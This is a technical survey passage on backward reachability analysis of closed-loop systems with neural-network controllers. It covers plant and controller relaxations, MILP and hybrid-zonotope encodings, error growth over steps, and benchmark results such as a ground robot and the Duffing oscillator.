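Which plants have this problem? Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GPU-Parallel Linearization Error Bounds for Real-Time Robust Optimal Control*, bound the error of replacing a plant by its tangent plane, and treat states and inputs as one list of variables. By Taylor's theorem, the error is

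½ Σⱼ Σₖ Hⱼₖ·dⱼ·dₖ,

where dⱼ is the distance of variable j from the point of tangency and Hⱼₖ is a second derivative of the plant. For v·cos θ, the second derivatives that are not zero are −sin θ (for v and θ together) and −v·cos θ (for θ twice). Both multiply input distances only, so doubling the input ranges makes the error bound at least four times larger.

If every second derivative that involves an input is zero, the input range drops out of the formula. This holds for a plant that simply adds u, such as the scalar example. *Exploiting Over-Approximation Errors as Preview Information for Nonlinear Control* (Aspeel, Girard and Alves Lima, 2025) likewise shows that the error depends on x alone for any approximation that keeps the plant's input term, because that term cancels when the approximation is subtracted from the plant.

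The Unicycle benchmark also contains v·cos θ, but its speed v and heading θ are states, and the network controls only how fast they change. Looser control bounds therefore do not change the plant error in the same step, though they can widen the ranges of v and θ that another step has to cover.

Encoding the controller exactly still leaves some error in the bounds on a plant like the ground robot. In its second round, BReach-MILP recomputes the plant's bounds over the smaller box of states but still uses the full control limits. The network's output range over that box would often be narrower, but finding it exactly takes two more MILPs per control input and sometimes helps little. For example, the robot's network represents headings as numbers from 0 to 2π, and on one side of the obstacle the desired heading jumps from near 0 to near 2π as the robot crosses the horizontal axis. Because a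 ReLU network is continuous, it outputs all the headings in between, so its true range over any box containing this crossing is almost the full circle.

### The scalar example with one or both parts relaxed

The scalar example x' = x² + u, u = ReLU(1 − x) is small enough to switch each relaxation on and off. States again lie in [0, 2], and the target is [1.44, 1.96]. The relaxed plant replaces v = x² by 2x − 1 ≤ v ≤ 2x. The relaxed controller replaces the ReLU by the smallest triangle that contains its graph,

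u ≥ 0, u ≥ 1 − x, u ≤ 1 − x/2.

These are the constraints that remain of the MILP encoding when d may take any value between 0 and 1.

| | Exact controller | Relaxed controller |
|---|---|---|
| Exact plant | [1.2, 1.4] | [0.959, 1.4] |
| Relaxed plant | [0.44, 1.48] | [0.293, 1.48] |

With only the controller relaxed, the lower end is x = 0.959, where x² + 1 − x/2 reaches 1.44. The upper end stays at 1.4 because the triangle's lower edges follow the ReLU exactly. With both the plant and the controller relaxed, the highest possible next state is 2x + 1 − x/2 = 1.5x + 1, which reaches 1.44 at x = 0.293.

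Relaxing the controller alone makes the set 0.241 longer than the true one, and relaxing the plant alone makes it 0.840 longer. Relaxing both makes it 0.987 longer, which is less than the sum of 1.081. The triangle is loosest at x = 1, where its upper edge is 0.5 too high. The plant's error moves the lower end of the set down to 0.44, where the upper edge is only 0.22 too high, so the controller's error has less effect there.

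In other loops, the joint excess can be larger than the sum of the separate ones. Suppose every state in a region misses the target by 0.15, and each relaxation can shift the next state towards the target by 0.1. The solver rules out the whole region with either relaxation alone, so the separate excesses are zero, but it rules out none of the region with both. The scalar example therefore does not establish a general law.

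Refinement still works when both the plant and the controller are relaxed. Each pass in the table builds a new chord, midpoint tangent and triangle over the previous box.

| Pass | Region | Largest plant error | Largest controller error | Resulting box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [0, 2] | 1 | 0.5 | [0.2933, 1.4800] |
| 2 | [0.2933, 1.4800] | 0.352 | 0.286 | [0.8429, 1.4800] |
| 3 | [0.8429, 1.4800] | 0.101 | 0.118 | [1.1186, 1.4245] |
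| 4 | [1.1186, 1.4245] | 0.023 | 0 | [1.1928, 1.4065] |
| 5 | [1.1928, 1.4065] | 0.011 | 0 | [1.1994, 1.4039] |
| 6 | [1.1994, 1.4039] | 0.010 | 0 | [1.2000, 1.4037] |

From the fourth pass on, the region lies above 1, so the ReLU is always off and the controller error is zero. With the same stopping rule as before (α = 0.01), the algorithm stops after six passes at practically the same box that it reached in five with the exact controller. The relaxed version avoids the binary variable that the exact version needed in its first two passes.

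The two errors shrink at different rates. The plant error is proportional to the square of the region's width. The triangle's largest error is at the kink. If the ReLU's input ranges from l < 0 to h > 0, it equals

−l·h / (h − l),

which is at most a quarter of h − l. It therefore shrinks only in proportion to the width, and by the third pass it exceeds the plant error. Here the kink then drops out of the region. If states on both sides of the kink really did reach the target, it would stay inside every region, and the controller error would never vanish completely. A network with hundreds of neurons has hundreds of kinks, and some of them will usually cross the true set.

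### Choosing what to relax

A method can relax some neurons and encode the others exactly. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) lets the user limit the number of binary variables. Its method first computes an input range [l, h] for every neuron and scores each unstable one by the area of its triangle relaxation, −l·h/2. It then encodes the highest-scoring neurons exactly, up to the limit, and uses triangles for the rest. A neuron with the range [−2, 2] scores 2 and one with [−0.1, 3] scores 0.15, so the first has priority. The ranking covers all layers and time steps together, whereas most earlier methods ranked each layer separately.

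Zhang and Xu prove that raising the limit never enlarges the forward or backward outer set. The set is exact once the limit reaches the number of unstable neurons. In the hybrid zonotope that stores the result, relaxing a neuron replaces its binary variable with a continuous one and leaves the number of equations unchanged.

The area score is a rough guide because it doesn't account for how the rest of the network uses a neuron's output. A large triangle hardly matters if the weights that follow it are close to zero. Zhang and Xu mention that other scores could replace it. Their plant is also a ReLU network, trained to imitate the real dynamics, so their sets have no error from relaxing the plant. The results they call exact are exact for the trained model, which may differ from the physical system.

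Another way to reduce the controller error is to split the region and relax the network separately on each piece. Rober and colleagues do this for linear plants and give a rule for choosing where to split. They sample states at random, keep those that reach the target and draw a box around them. Any outer box must contain this one, so splitting inside it cannot tighten the result. The algorithm first splits the piece furthest from the sampled box, because that piece could enlarge the outer box most. It stops splitting a piece once the relaxed loop cannot reach the target from it.

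On a linearised quadrotor with six state variables, a uniform grid needed five intervals per variable, or 15,625 pieces, and took 1,365 seconds to prove that the quadrotor avoids an obstacle. The guided rule needed a budget of 750 pieces and took 28 seconds. Guided splitting should also work for nonlinear plants, where each split would tighten the plant's bounds as well, but the experiment does not test this.

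Smooth activations leave fewer options, but an analyst can bound tanh with several line segments, as OVERT does for the plant. By the chord formula, ten equal segments keep the error below 0.001 for inputs between 0 and 1. A hundred tanh neurons bounded this way may need about a thousand binary variables, compared with at most a hundred for the same number of ReLUs.

### One graph for the plant and the controller

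When a method relaxes both the plant and the controller, bounding them together can give a tighter result than bounding them separately. Suppose the plant alone would leave x unchanged, the controller subtracts x/2, and x lies in [−1, 1]. Separate bounds put the plant's term in [−1, 1] and the controller's in [−0.5, 0.5], so the bound on the next state is [−1.5, 1.5]. Combining the terms first gives x/2, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023) derives both kinds of bound for forward analysis. The tighter one adds the plant's coefficients to the controller's before separating positive from negative effects.

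*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande et al., September 2026) applies this idea to nonlinear plants with CLIPPER, a GPU verifier that represents the loop as a graph. At each time step, the state feeds into the controller's neurons and into nodes for the plant's nonlinear functions, and a final affine node combines the results into the next state.

Every nonlinear node needs one affine lower bound and one affine upper bound. For the neurons, CLIPPER uses standard bounds from network verification. For the plant, it starts with the grid of upper and lower values from OvertPoly. The user or an optimiser chooses a slope, and CLIPPER shifts a plane with that slope until it lies above all the upper values. It finds the lower bound in the same way, with a plane below all the lower values. For x² with upper values 0, 1 and 4 at x = 0, 1 and 2, a slope of 2 gives the upper bound 2x, and a slope of 1 gives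 the looser but still valid bound x + 2. Because every slope gives a valid bound, CLIPPER can adjust the slopes by gradient descent without risking a false proof.

To bound a quantity such as the next state, the verifier replaces each node by its affine bound, working from the output to the input, until only the initial state is left. In the scalar example, v ≤ 2x and u ≤ 1 − x/2 combine to x' ≤ 1.5x + 1, which gives an upper bound of 4 on [0, 2], equal to the true maximum. Adding the largest v and the largest u separately would give a bound of 5.

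When the final bound is too loose, CLIPPER splits a neuron or a state, and the state can be one in the middle of the time horizon. Splitting a state tightens the bounds of every plant function that depends on it and narrows the controller's inputs at that step. CLIPPER chooses a split by using the gradient of the final bound to estimate how much each option would tighten that bound.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from the 2025 ARCH competition, using the same discrete-time plants for every tool. The property is false in four of the problems, so for those they compared only the computed reachable sets.

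| Tool | Problems solved | Bounds plant and controller in a shared format |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 10 | yes |
| CORA | 8 | yes |
| immrax | 7 | no |
| CROWN-Reach | 4 | no |
| OvertPoly | 4 | yes |
| OVERTVerify | 4 | yes |

The two MILP tools at the bottom could not accept eight problems, seven of them because the controller used tanh or the sigmoid. No tool solved the remaining two, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. CORA produced the smallest final set on six problems and CLIPPER on two. CORA was also about six times faster on the Unicycle. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that CLIPPER loses precision because it stores every reachable set as a box.

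These results are consistent with joint bounds being better, but they do not isolate the effect of joint bounds, because the tools also differ in how they store sets and bound functions. Two smaller experiments tested parts of CLIPPER's design directly.

Splitting each of the Unicycle's products into simpler functions, as OVERT does, made the set after 15 steps 3.3 times smaller by volume than CLIPPER's single enclosure, but took 88 seconds instead of 12. Because the set has four dimensions, CLIPPER's is only about a third wider on average.

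The second experiment allowed splits of the initial state only, as is usual when verifying a network on its own. With the same number of pieces, splitting intermediate states as well made the final sets 1.4 times smaller on the Unicycle and 1.7 times smaller on Attitude. It also took 25 per cent longer on the Unicycle and 15 per cent longer on Attitude, so the gain would probably be smaller if both versions had equal time.

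CLIPPER never chose to split a neuron in any of these competition problems. Akinwande and colleagues attribute this to the plant, which caused most of the error that affected the final bounds. On the Unicycle, only seven of the controller's 500 neurons were unstable in the first pass. Their explanation is consistent with the finding of Sidrane and colleagues that the network's binary variables slow a MILP solver more than the plant's do, since that finding concerns running time rather than precision.

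All these tests are forward analyses, so the neuron count is limited evidence about backward methods. The Unicycle's forward analysis starts from a tiny set, 0.05 wide in each position coordinate and 0.01 in heading and speed. The first passes of a backward analysis cover a whole operating region, where many more of the 500 neurons are likely to be unstable, so the controller error could be much larger.

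In a test with a camera-based braking system, by contrast, all the relaxation error comes from the controller, because the plant is linear. The controller is a large network that generates an image of the road and computes a braking force from it. An earlier method by Cai, Fan and Bak divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 of them undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of these, but 1,105 needed only a simple argument about stopping distances that does not involve the network. Bounding the network settled the other 11. Akinwande and colleagues expect that the remaining cells will require splitting neurons, which CLIPPER can do but did not select in this test either.

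## Going back several steps

To prove that a robot avoids an obstacle for ten steps, an analyst needs ten outer sets, one for each number of steps before a collision. The simplest way to get them is to repeat the one-step calculation, using each outer set as the next target, so every false alarm becomes part of that target. Whether false alarms increase or decrease as the calculation repeats depends on how the loop moves neighbouring states.

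### How error travels backwards

Suppose every state in the latest outer set is within distance d of the true backprojection set. When the solver goes back one more step, it accepts only states that the real loop takes to within e of this outer set, where e is the one-step error from the plant and controller relaxations. The real loop therefore takes each accepted state x to within d + e of some state y' in the true set.

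Now suppose that y' has a predecessor y in the operating region, and that the loop separates states by a factor of at least m:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≥ m|x − y|.

Since y belongs to the true set one step earlier, and |f(x) − f(y)| is at most d + e, the new excess is at most

(d + e) / m.

If the method then draws a box around the accepted states, the largest distance from any point in the box to its nearest accepted state has to be added. In one dimension, this distance is zero when the true set is a single interval.

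Starting from an exact target, t steps without box error give an excess of at most e(1/m + 1/m² + … + 1/mᵗ). For e = 0.01 this comes to:

| Loop | After 1 step | After 5 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles distances (m = 2) | 0.005 | 0.0097 | 0.01 |
| Preserves distances (m = 1) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Halves distances (m = 0.5) | 0.02 | 0.62 | 20.5 |

Stepping backward through an expanding loop shrinks old errors faster than new ones are added, so the excess never exceeds e/(m − 1). If the loop is contracting, the errors grow exponentially with the number of steps until the outer set fills the operating region and no longer excludes any state.

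In the scalar example, the loop expands distances between the relevant states, so going back a step shrinks the error. After four passes of refinement, the outer set was [1.1990, 1.4041], about 0.005 longer than the true set [1.2, 1.4]. All these states come from above 1, where the loop squares the state, so the exact preimage runs from √1.1990 to √1.4041, or [1.0950, 1.1850]. The true two-step set is [1.0954, 1.1832], so the excess has fallen to about 0.002. In practice, the second step is also approximated, which adds error. Starting from the final one-step box, [1.1999, 1.4037], and refining again gives [1.0954, 1.1856]. This is 0.0025 too long, of which 0.0016 comes from the first step and 0.0009 from the second.

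For the contracting loop x' = 0.5x with target [0.4, 0.6], the true set of predecessors is [0.8, 1.2]. Each step back doubles any excess length, so if the target interval is too long by 0.005, the predecessor interval is too long by 0.01 after one step and by 5.12 after ten.

The true set also grows, from a length of 0.2 to 204.8, so the excess remains 2.5 per cent of its length. The same is true in the scalar example, where both the set and its excess shrink by more than half. But a safety proof depends on the absolute excess, because the outer set must not touch the starting region.

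### Wider sets have looser relaxations

We have treated e as constant so far, but it depends on the width of the region over which the software builds the relaxations. With a fixed number of pieces, the error of a chord is proportional to the square of that width.

In a loop that halves distances, the sets double in width with each step back, so e quadruples. If the first step adds an excess of 1 per cent of the set's width, the second adds 2 per cent and the third 4 per cent. After five steps the total is 31 per cent, without counting the extra width that the excess itself causes. In a loop that doubles distances, the steps add 1, 0.5, 0.25 per cent and so on, and the total stays below 2 per cent.

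BReach-MILP fixes a tolerance instead of a number of pieces. This stops the plant error from growing, but wider sets then need more pieces. More neurons also tend to be unstable in a wider set.

### Several dimensions

A loop with several state variables can expand distances in one direction and contract them in another. If it doubles x₁ and halves x₂, a backward step halves the excess in x₁ and doubles the excess in x₂. The bound has to use m = 0.5, the factor for the worst direction. For a linear loop, m is the smallest singular value of its matrix.

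Repeating the one-step bound can be very pessimistic, because the worst direction may change. For example, a point mass drifting without control follows p' = p + v and v' = v. One step has m ≈ 0.618, so applying the bound ten times allows an error to grow 123-fold. Ten steps together give p' = p + 10v and v' = v, which has m ≈ 0.099, so the true factor is about 10.

*Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* (Mitchell, 2007) describes the same problem for differential equations. Small errors grow or shrink at rates that depend on the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix of the plant's partial derivatives. Reversing time changes the sign of every eigenvalue, so strong contraction becomes strong expansion. One example is a toggle circuit, whose output has twice the period of its input. Contraction had already helped forward analysis verify this circuit, but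 Mitchell calculated that backward errors could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ or more within a short simulation.

The analysis concerns rounding errors, but relaxation errors grow by the same factors and start much larger. Mitchell also notes that the difficulty comes from the set being computed, not the algorithm. Encoding the network in its ordinary direction, as the methods for neural loops do, therefore does not avoid it. A controller that brings a vehicle to the same path from many starting points has to contract distances, so good stabilising controllers are likely to be hard to analyse over many backward steps.

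### When the loop is not one-to-one

If two different states have the same successor, no positive m satisfies the condition for both. The bound can still hold on each branch separately, but a small excess may add a branch that contains no true predecessors.

In the scalar example, the true set four steps before the target is about [1.023, 1.043]. Suppose the outer set extended down to 0.99, an excess of 0.033. The loop sends 0 to 1 and 0.01 to about 0.99, so the states between 0 and 0.01 would join the next outer set. These states are one unit away from the true five-step set. A box containing both would also include everything in between, making it about a hundred times as long as the true set.

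The bound also fails when a set has no predecessors. For states up to 1, the same loop gives x' = 0.75 + (x − 0.5)², so none of them reaches the interval [0.7, 0.74]. If an excess of 0.02 moves the upper end to 0.76, the computed predecessor set is [0.4, 0.6], although the true set is empty.

### Concrete and symbolic analysis

Sidrane and colleagues introduced the terms concrete and symbolic for forward analysis, and the backward methods adopted them. *Concrete analysis* goes back one step at a time and replaces each result by a box. For two steps, the first problem finds a box O₁ around all states y that satisfy

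- (y, w, z) satisfies the relaxed plant,
- w = π(y),
- z in T.

The second problem finds a box around all states x that satisfy

- (x, u, y) satisfies the relaxed plant,
- u = π(x),
- y in O₁.

The second problem no longer contains z. It accepts any y in the box, including the corners that do not lead to the target.

*Symbolic analysis* puts both steps into one problem:

- (x, u, y) satisfies the relaxed plant over D₂, and u = π(x),
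- (y, w, z) satisfies the relaxed plant over D₁, and w = π(y),
- x in D₂, y in D₁, z in T.

The solver minimises and maximises only the coordinates of x, and y still has to lead to the target under the relaxed loop. The region D₁ contains all true states one step before the target, and D₂ contains all true states two steps before it.

A loop that rotates the plane by 45 degrees at every step shows how much this can matter. Rotation preserves distances, so m = 1, and the relaxations can be exact because the loop is linear. If the target is a square with sides parallel to the axes, the true set one step earlier is the same square rotated by 45 degrees, and the box around it is √2 times as wide as the target. A concrete analysis repeats this enlargement at every step, so after eight steps the box is 16 times as wide as the target. This growth from repeated boxing is called the *wrapping effect*.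 A symbolic analysis of eight steps returns the true set, which is the original square because eight rotations make a full turn.

Symbolic analysis removes the box error from the intermediate steps, but the relaxation errors still accumulate. Rober and colleagues saw this when they applied their symbolic method for linear plants to a double integrator. Even with 100 by 100 pieces per set, the final outer set contained false alarms, because the constraints could only require intermediate states to lie in the earlier boxes, not in the true sets inside them.

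### The cost of adding steps

A symbolic problem includes a separate copy of the state, the control input, the plant's bounds and the whole network for each step. The controller of the ground robot described below has 30 ReLUs. Computing nine steps concretely means solving nine problems, each with at most 30 binary variables for the network, while a single symbolic problem covering all nine steps has up to 270.

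In *TTT*, Sidrane and Tumova (2024) estimate the worst case, in which a solver has to try every combination of binary values. With N binary variables per step, k symbolic steps can require about 2^(kN) cases, compared with k·2^N for concrete steps. For the robot, that is about 10⁸¹ cases with symbolic steps and ten billion with concrete steps. Solvers usually discard most combinations without trying them, so real running times grow far more slowly, but even the five-step problems of Akinwande and colleagues reached time limits on the larger benchmarks.

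Narrow regions help because they make neurons stable. Zhang and Xu's limit on binary variables also helps over long horizons. Without it, the description of a set grows in proportion to the total number of unstable neurons across all time steps.

An analyst interested in only one starting region may not need the sets. The analyst can instead pose a single symbolic problem over the whole horizon, requiring the first state to lie in the starting region and the last to lie in the obstacle. If the problem has no solution, the system is safe. This check is the same in forward and backward analysis. On TORA, with a controller of three layers of 100 neurons, Sidrane and colleagues took more than 18 hours to compute forward sets for 15 steps, but under nine minutes to check directly whether the property could fail. The outer sets are still useful when the starting region may change, since the analyst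 can check a new region against them without solving another problem.

### Hybrid analysis

*Hybrid analysis*, which Sidrane and colleagues call hybrid-symbolic, combines the two methods. A backward version works as follows.

1. Go back k steps concretely and keep the box from each step.
2. Use these boxes as the regions D₁, D₂ and so on, and solve one symbolic problem for all k steps.
3. Replace the last box by the tighter result and continue from there.

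In a forward analysis of a pendulum over 25 steps, with a controller of two layers of 50 neurons, concrete analysis took less than four minutes but could not prove the safety property. Adding symbolic steps at times 10, 20 and 25 made the proof possible but raised the time to just under 12 minutes. On the adaptive cruise control benchmark, symbolic steps tightened the sets only modestly, which Sidrane and colleagues attribute to the loop itself.

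In those experiments, Sidrane and colleagues chose by hand when symbolic steps would occur. The algorithm of Sidrane and Tumova chooses these times automatically from a time budget. It first computes symbolic sets over one step, two steps, three steps and so on, always from the initial set. When it estimates that a longer problem would exceed the budget, it stops searching and covers the remaining horizon in jumps of the longest length that worked.

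The search is long at the beginning because early errors have the most steps in which to compound. The starting set also matters, since a short problem that starts from a tight set can give a better result than a long one that starts from a loose set.

On pendulum, TORA and car benchmarks, the algorithm took 20 to 70 per cent less time than the hand-chosen schedules to reach a similar error. A larger budget usually reduced the error. All the tests were forward analyses. Sidrane and Tumova expect the algorithm to work for backward analysis too, but the best schedule may differ there, because a loop that shrinks errors forwards enlarges them backwards.

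The backward part can also be short. The FABRIC strategy of Akinwande and colleagues runs forwards from the starting region for most of the horizon and backwards from the obstacle for the rest. The system is safe if no forward set touches the obstacle and the last forward set touches none of the backward outer sets. Akinwande and colleagues went back five of 20 steps on TORA, three of 50 on the Unicycle and two of ten on Attitude, because they expect a backward step to take more computation than a forward one.

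| System | Forward analysis alone | Forward and backward |
|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2–3 s | 6–9 s |
| Unicycle | 1,158–2,928 s | 260–409 s |
| Attitude | 5,823–7,223 s | 3,459–4,182 s |

The ranges cover controllers of three sizes, and the times are for avoidance proofs only. On TORA, the backward part took more time than it saved. On the Unicycle, the combination was four to seven times faster, although it replaced only three forward steps. The last steps of a long forward analysis can be slow to compute because the sets have grown by then.

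### The ground robot

Rober and colleagues tested concrete analysis on the ground robot whose controller sets both speed and heading. Its position (p, q) changes once per second according to

p' = p + v·cos θ, q' = q + v·sin θ.

The robot has to travel from left to right past an obstacle at the origin. Rober and colleagues defined a field of desired velocities that goes around the obstacle and trained a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 10 neurons to reproduce it. The training data contained about a million points between −6 and 6 in each coordinate, sampled more densely near critical areas such as the obstacle.

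BReach-MILP computed nine concrete steps backward from the obstacle. It built the relaxed plant over the whole operating region once and reused it for the first round of every step. None of the nine outer sets touched the starting region to the left of the obstacle, which proved that a robot starting there cannot hit the obstacle within nine steps.

In the nonlinear version of the problem, however, the outer sets unexpectedly moved further to the right with every step, suggesting that a robot that had already passed the obstacle could turn round and drive back into it. In the linear version, where the network outputs horizontal and vertical velocity, all the outer sets stayed close to the obstacle.

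Samples from the first backprojection set confirmed that this happens. The cause is that the desired heading jumps between 0 and 2π along the horizontal axis to the right of the obstacle. Headings near 0 and near 2π both point right, but as the robot crosses the axis, the network also outputs every heading in between, including π, which points left, straight at the obstacle.

The robot therefore drives the wrong way in a thin strip along the axis. From a state in this strip, it can move left into the part next to the obstacle and then into the obstacle, so each earlier set lies further to the right.

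The error recursion suggests that the true sets soon become very thin. Suppose the heading turns through the full circle over a height of 0.1, at a speed of 1. Where the heading is π, a small vertical shift changes the next vertical position by about 64 times as much, so each step back makes the true set about 64 times thinner. Horizontal distances stay roughly the same, so horizontal errors add up instead of shrinking. Random testing could easily miss such a thin strip, and someone running a forward analysis from the left of the obstacle would have no reason to examine it.

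Measuring headings between 0 and 2π happened to help the proof. With headings between −π and π, the jump would occur to the left of the obstacle, where the robot sometimes has to back away from it. Rober and colleagues conclude that the sets would then move left into the starting region and the system would be unsafe. A network that outputs the two velocity components, as in the linear version, avoids this jump.

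The proof covers nine steps and does not rule out a collision at the tenth. A backward analysis can sometimes cover all later steps too. If a concrete step produces an outer set that lies inside the previous one, the previous set contains all its own predecessors, and therefore every earlier state that can lead to it, however many steps one goes back. Rober and colleagues used this argument for a linearised quadrotor. Its first outer set lay inside the obstacle, so no state outside the obstacle could ever lead into it, provided the quadrotor stayed in the operating region. The argument does not apply to the ground robot, because its sets keep moving to the right.

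Concrete analysis was accurate enough for the safety proof, but Rober and colleagues also tried a hybrid version on the same robot with an arbitrary target. They added a symbolic step after every third concrete one and compared the boxes with the true sets, which they estimated by simulating 50,000 random states. The symbolic boxes were visibly tighter than the concrete ones at the same step. Rober and colleagues give no volumes or running times, so the test does not show whether the extra computation was worthwhile. Both kinds of box became looser as the analysis went further back, partly because errors accumulated in the concrete steps and partly because the true sets became less rectangular. A symbolic step cannot remove the looseness due to shape, since its result is still a box.

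## Carrying unions of polytopes instead of boxes

As the diagonal strip showed, a box can be much larger than the tilted set inside it, and the excess area can grow with each step back. This happens with the earlier drifting point mass, p' = p + v and v' = v, when the target is a square of side 0.5 centred on zero velocity. Each step back shears the square, because a faster mass must have started further away. The true set keeps its area of 0.25, but after t steps back its positions span a width of 0.5(1 + t). After five steps, the smallest box around the set has six times its area.

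A box around a curved set wastes less space, but still a good deal. The ring of points whose distance from the origin is between 1 and 2 has an area of 9.42, and the box around it has an area of 16. Sixteen trapezoids placed side by side can cover the ring with a total area of 9.67. If a set is in pieces, the box around it also includes the gaps between them.

Zhang and colleagues keep each outer set as a union of polytopes, stored as a hybrid zonotope. They call their method for nonlinear plants BReachNonlin-HZ.

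### Hybrid zonotopes

A *zonotope* is the image of a cube under an affine map. It consists of all points Gξ + c, where every entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1. The columns of G are its *generators*. A *constrained zonotope* uses only those points of the cube that satisfy some linear equations Aξ = b, and every polytope can be written in this form. A *hybrid zonotope* adds variables that must be either −1 or 1:

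Z = {G_c ξ_c + G_b ξ_b + c : A_c ξ_c + A_b ξ_b = b}.

Here ξ_c lies in the cube and ξ_b holds the binary variables. Fixing their values leaves a constrained zonotope, which is a possibly empty polytope. A hybrid zonotope with n binary variables is therefore a union of at most 2ⁿ polytopes.

The controller of the scalar example, u = ReLU(1 − x), makes a small one. For x in [0, 2], its graph is the set of points (x, u) with

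x = 0.5 + 0.5ξ₁ + 0.5ξ₂ + 0.5d,
u = 0.5 − 0.5ξ₂,
ξ₁ + ξ₃ + d = 1,
ξ₂ + ξ₄ − d = 1,

where d is −1 or 1. If d = 1, the last equation forces ξ₂ and ξ₄ to be 1. Then u = 0, and x runs from 1 to 2 as ξ₁ varies. If d = −1, the third equation forces ξ₁ to be 1, which gives u = 1 − x for x between 0 and 1. These are the two straight pieces of the graph, with no error.

For a whole network, Zhang and colleagues write such a description for every neuron and add equations that relate each neuron's input to the previous layer's outputs. Each neuron adds four continuous variables, one binary variable and three equations. The counts are the same for a leaky ReLU, because only the slope of one piece changes.

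### Joining the plant, the controller and the target

BReachNonlin-HZ combines

- the controller's graph, which contains the pairs (x, u) with u = π(x),
- an enclosure of the plant's graph, which contains every true triple (x, u, x') and comes from OVERT or special ordered sets,
- the target, which contains the allowed values of x'.

The controller's graph, the plant's graph and the target are each a hybrid zonotope with its own variables. The method combines their variables and equations, then adds equations that set the controller's x and u equal to the plant's, and the plant's x' equal to a point of the target. The values of x that remain possible form an outer set, because every true transition into the target satisfies all the equations. This step needs no optimisation, since the software only copies matrices into larger ones.

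In the scalar example, one chord and one midpoint tangent over [0, 2] give x' = 2x + u − 0.5 + 0.5η, with η between −1 and 1. The target [1.44, 1.96] is 1.7 + 0.26τ, with τ in the same range. Setting the two equal and substituting for x and u gives

ξ₁ + 0.5ξ₂ + d + 0.5η − 0.26τ = 0.7.

This equation and the controller's two equations define the outer set. They restrict x to [0.44, 1] when d = −1 and to [1, 1.48] when d = 1. The union is [0.44, 1.48], the same interval obtained by optimisation in the first pass of refinement.

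A union is tighter than a box when the operating region is [−1, 2] and the true set has two pieces. Suppose the plant's enclosure has its own chord and tangent on each of [−1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, 2]. The outer set is then the union of [−0.605, −0.22] and [1.147, 1.403]. The box around both pieces is about three times as long as the two combined.

The gap matters even more at the next step. Going back exactly from the two pieces gives [−0.308, −0.130] and [1.071, 1.185], with a total length of 0.29. Going back from the box gives the whole interval [−0.308, 1.185], with a length of 1.49, because the loop sends all the states between those two intervals into the gap that the box has filled.

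### Where the MILPs return

The closed form does not directly show which states are in the outer set, or whether it is empty. To find out, a solver runs a MILP that minimizes the largest absolute value among the entries of ξ_c, subject to the equations and with every binary variable at −1 or 1. The set is non-empty exactly when this value can be at most 1. For a safety proof, the analyst adds equations that place x in the starting region and solves one such MILP for each number of steps.

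Refinement also requires MILPs. BReachNonlin-HZ first computes the backward reachable sets for all steps, using an enclosure of the plant over the whole operating region. For each step, it then finds the range of every variable that appears in a nonlinear term, rebuilds the plant's enclosure over these ranges, and repeats the calculation. Finding each range requires solving two MILPs. Variables that the plant only scales and adds keep their original ranges because narrowing them would not tighten the enclosure.

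The method builds the controller's graph only once, over the whole operating region. This loses no precision for a ReLU controller, but a neuron that is stable over a smaller region still has a binary variable.

In an earlier experiment with a linear plant, a double integrator, Zhang and colleagues spent most of the computing time proving safety. They computed five exact backprojection sets in 0.045 seconds, and the MILPs that proved safety took another 0.64 seconds. They also ran the methods of Rober, Everett and How, which return boxes and took 1.2 seconds without refinement and 11.7 seconds with it. Both methods reported a possible collision that cannot happen. The boxes only partly explain this false alarm, because the methods also relax the network. The running times are only roughly comparable, since one program was in MATLAB and the others in Python.

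### How the description grows

Each step back adds another copy of the controller's and the plant's descriptions, so the numbers of variables and equations grow linearly. The double integrator's controller had 15 neurons, plus two to enforce the control limits. After five steps, the hybrid zonotope had 352 continuous variables, 85 binary variables and 265 equations. The number of polytopes it could represent grew exponentially with the number of binary variables, reaching 2⁸⁵, or about 4 × 10²⁵.

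Most of these polytopes are empty. In the scalar example with three plant pieces, the ReLU has one binary variable and the plant has one per piece, which gives 16 combinations. Only two of them lead to the target. The solver can often rule out many combinations at once, which helps explain why the MILPs for the double integrator took less than a second.

In *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*, Zhang, Winn and colleagues (2025) call the single hybrid zonotope highly redundant for this reason and list the polytopes explicitly instead. They go through the network layer by layer and keep each pattern of active and inactive neurons that some state in the region produces. They then combine every pattern with every piece of the plant's enclosure, use a linear program to check whether each combination is empty, and delete the empty ones before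 the next step.

The list of polytopes may become very long. With 50 patterns and ten plant pieces, every polytope in the target produces up to 500 candidates, and each candidate that is kept becomes a target at the next step. Non-empty candidates cannot be dropped from an outer set to save time, because they may contain states that reach the target.

Another option is to simplify the network. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems With Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2024) includes a network reduction step in a hybrid zonotope method for forward and backward sets. The cap on binary variables introduced by Zhang and Xu (2026) serves the same purpose.

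### The Duffing oscillator with a ReLU controller

Zhang and colleagues tested BReachNonlin-HZ on the oscillator

x₁' = x₁ + 0.3x₂,
x₂' = 0.3x₁ + 0.82x₂ − 0.3x₁³ + 0.3u.

The operating region has x₁ between −2 and 1.1 and x₂ between −2 and 3, and the control input lies between 0 and 5. The target is a small square with both coordinates between 0.95 and 1.05. The controller has two hidden layers of 10 and 5 ReLU neurons, trained to imitate a published control policy. Ten breakpoints divide the cubic term into nine pieces. Each step therefore needs at least 24 binary variables, 15 for the neurons and nine for the plant. The paper reports the size of the description for eight steps, which together need at least 192 binary variables.

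The paper measures error as

(V_outer − V_true) / V_outer,

where V is the volume of a set, estimated by random sampling. This is the fraction of the outer set that consists of false alarms. It can never exceed 1, so large errors look closer together than they are. At 0.5 the outer set is twice as large as the true set, and at 0.9 it is ten times as large.

Zhang and colleagues measured the error of the set five steps before the target. One refinement pass reduced the error considerably, and further passes brought no improvement. This was true both for plant bounds from special ordered sets and for the tighter ones from OVERT. Computation time rose almost linearly with the number of passes, because refinement changes the numbers in the equations but adds no variables or equations.

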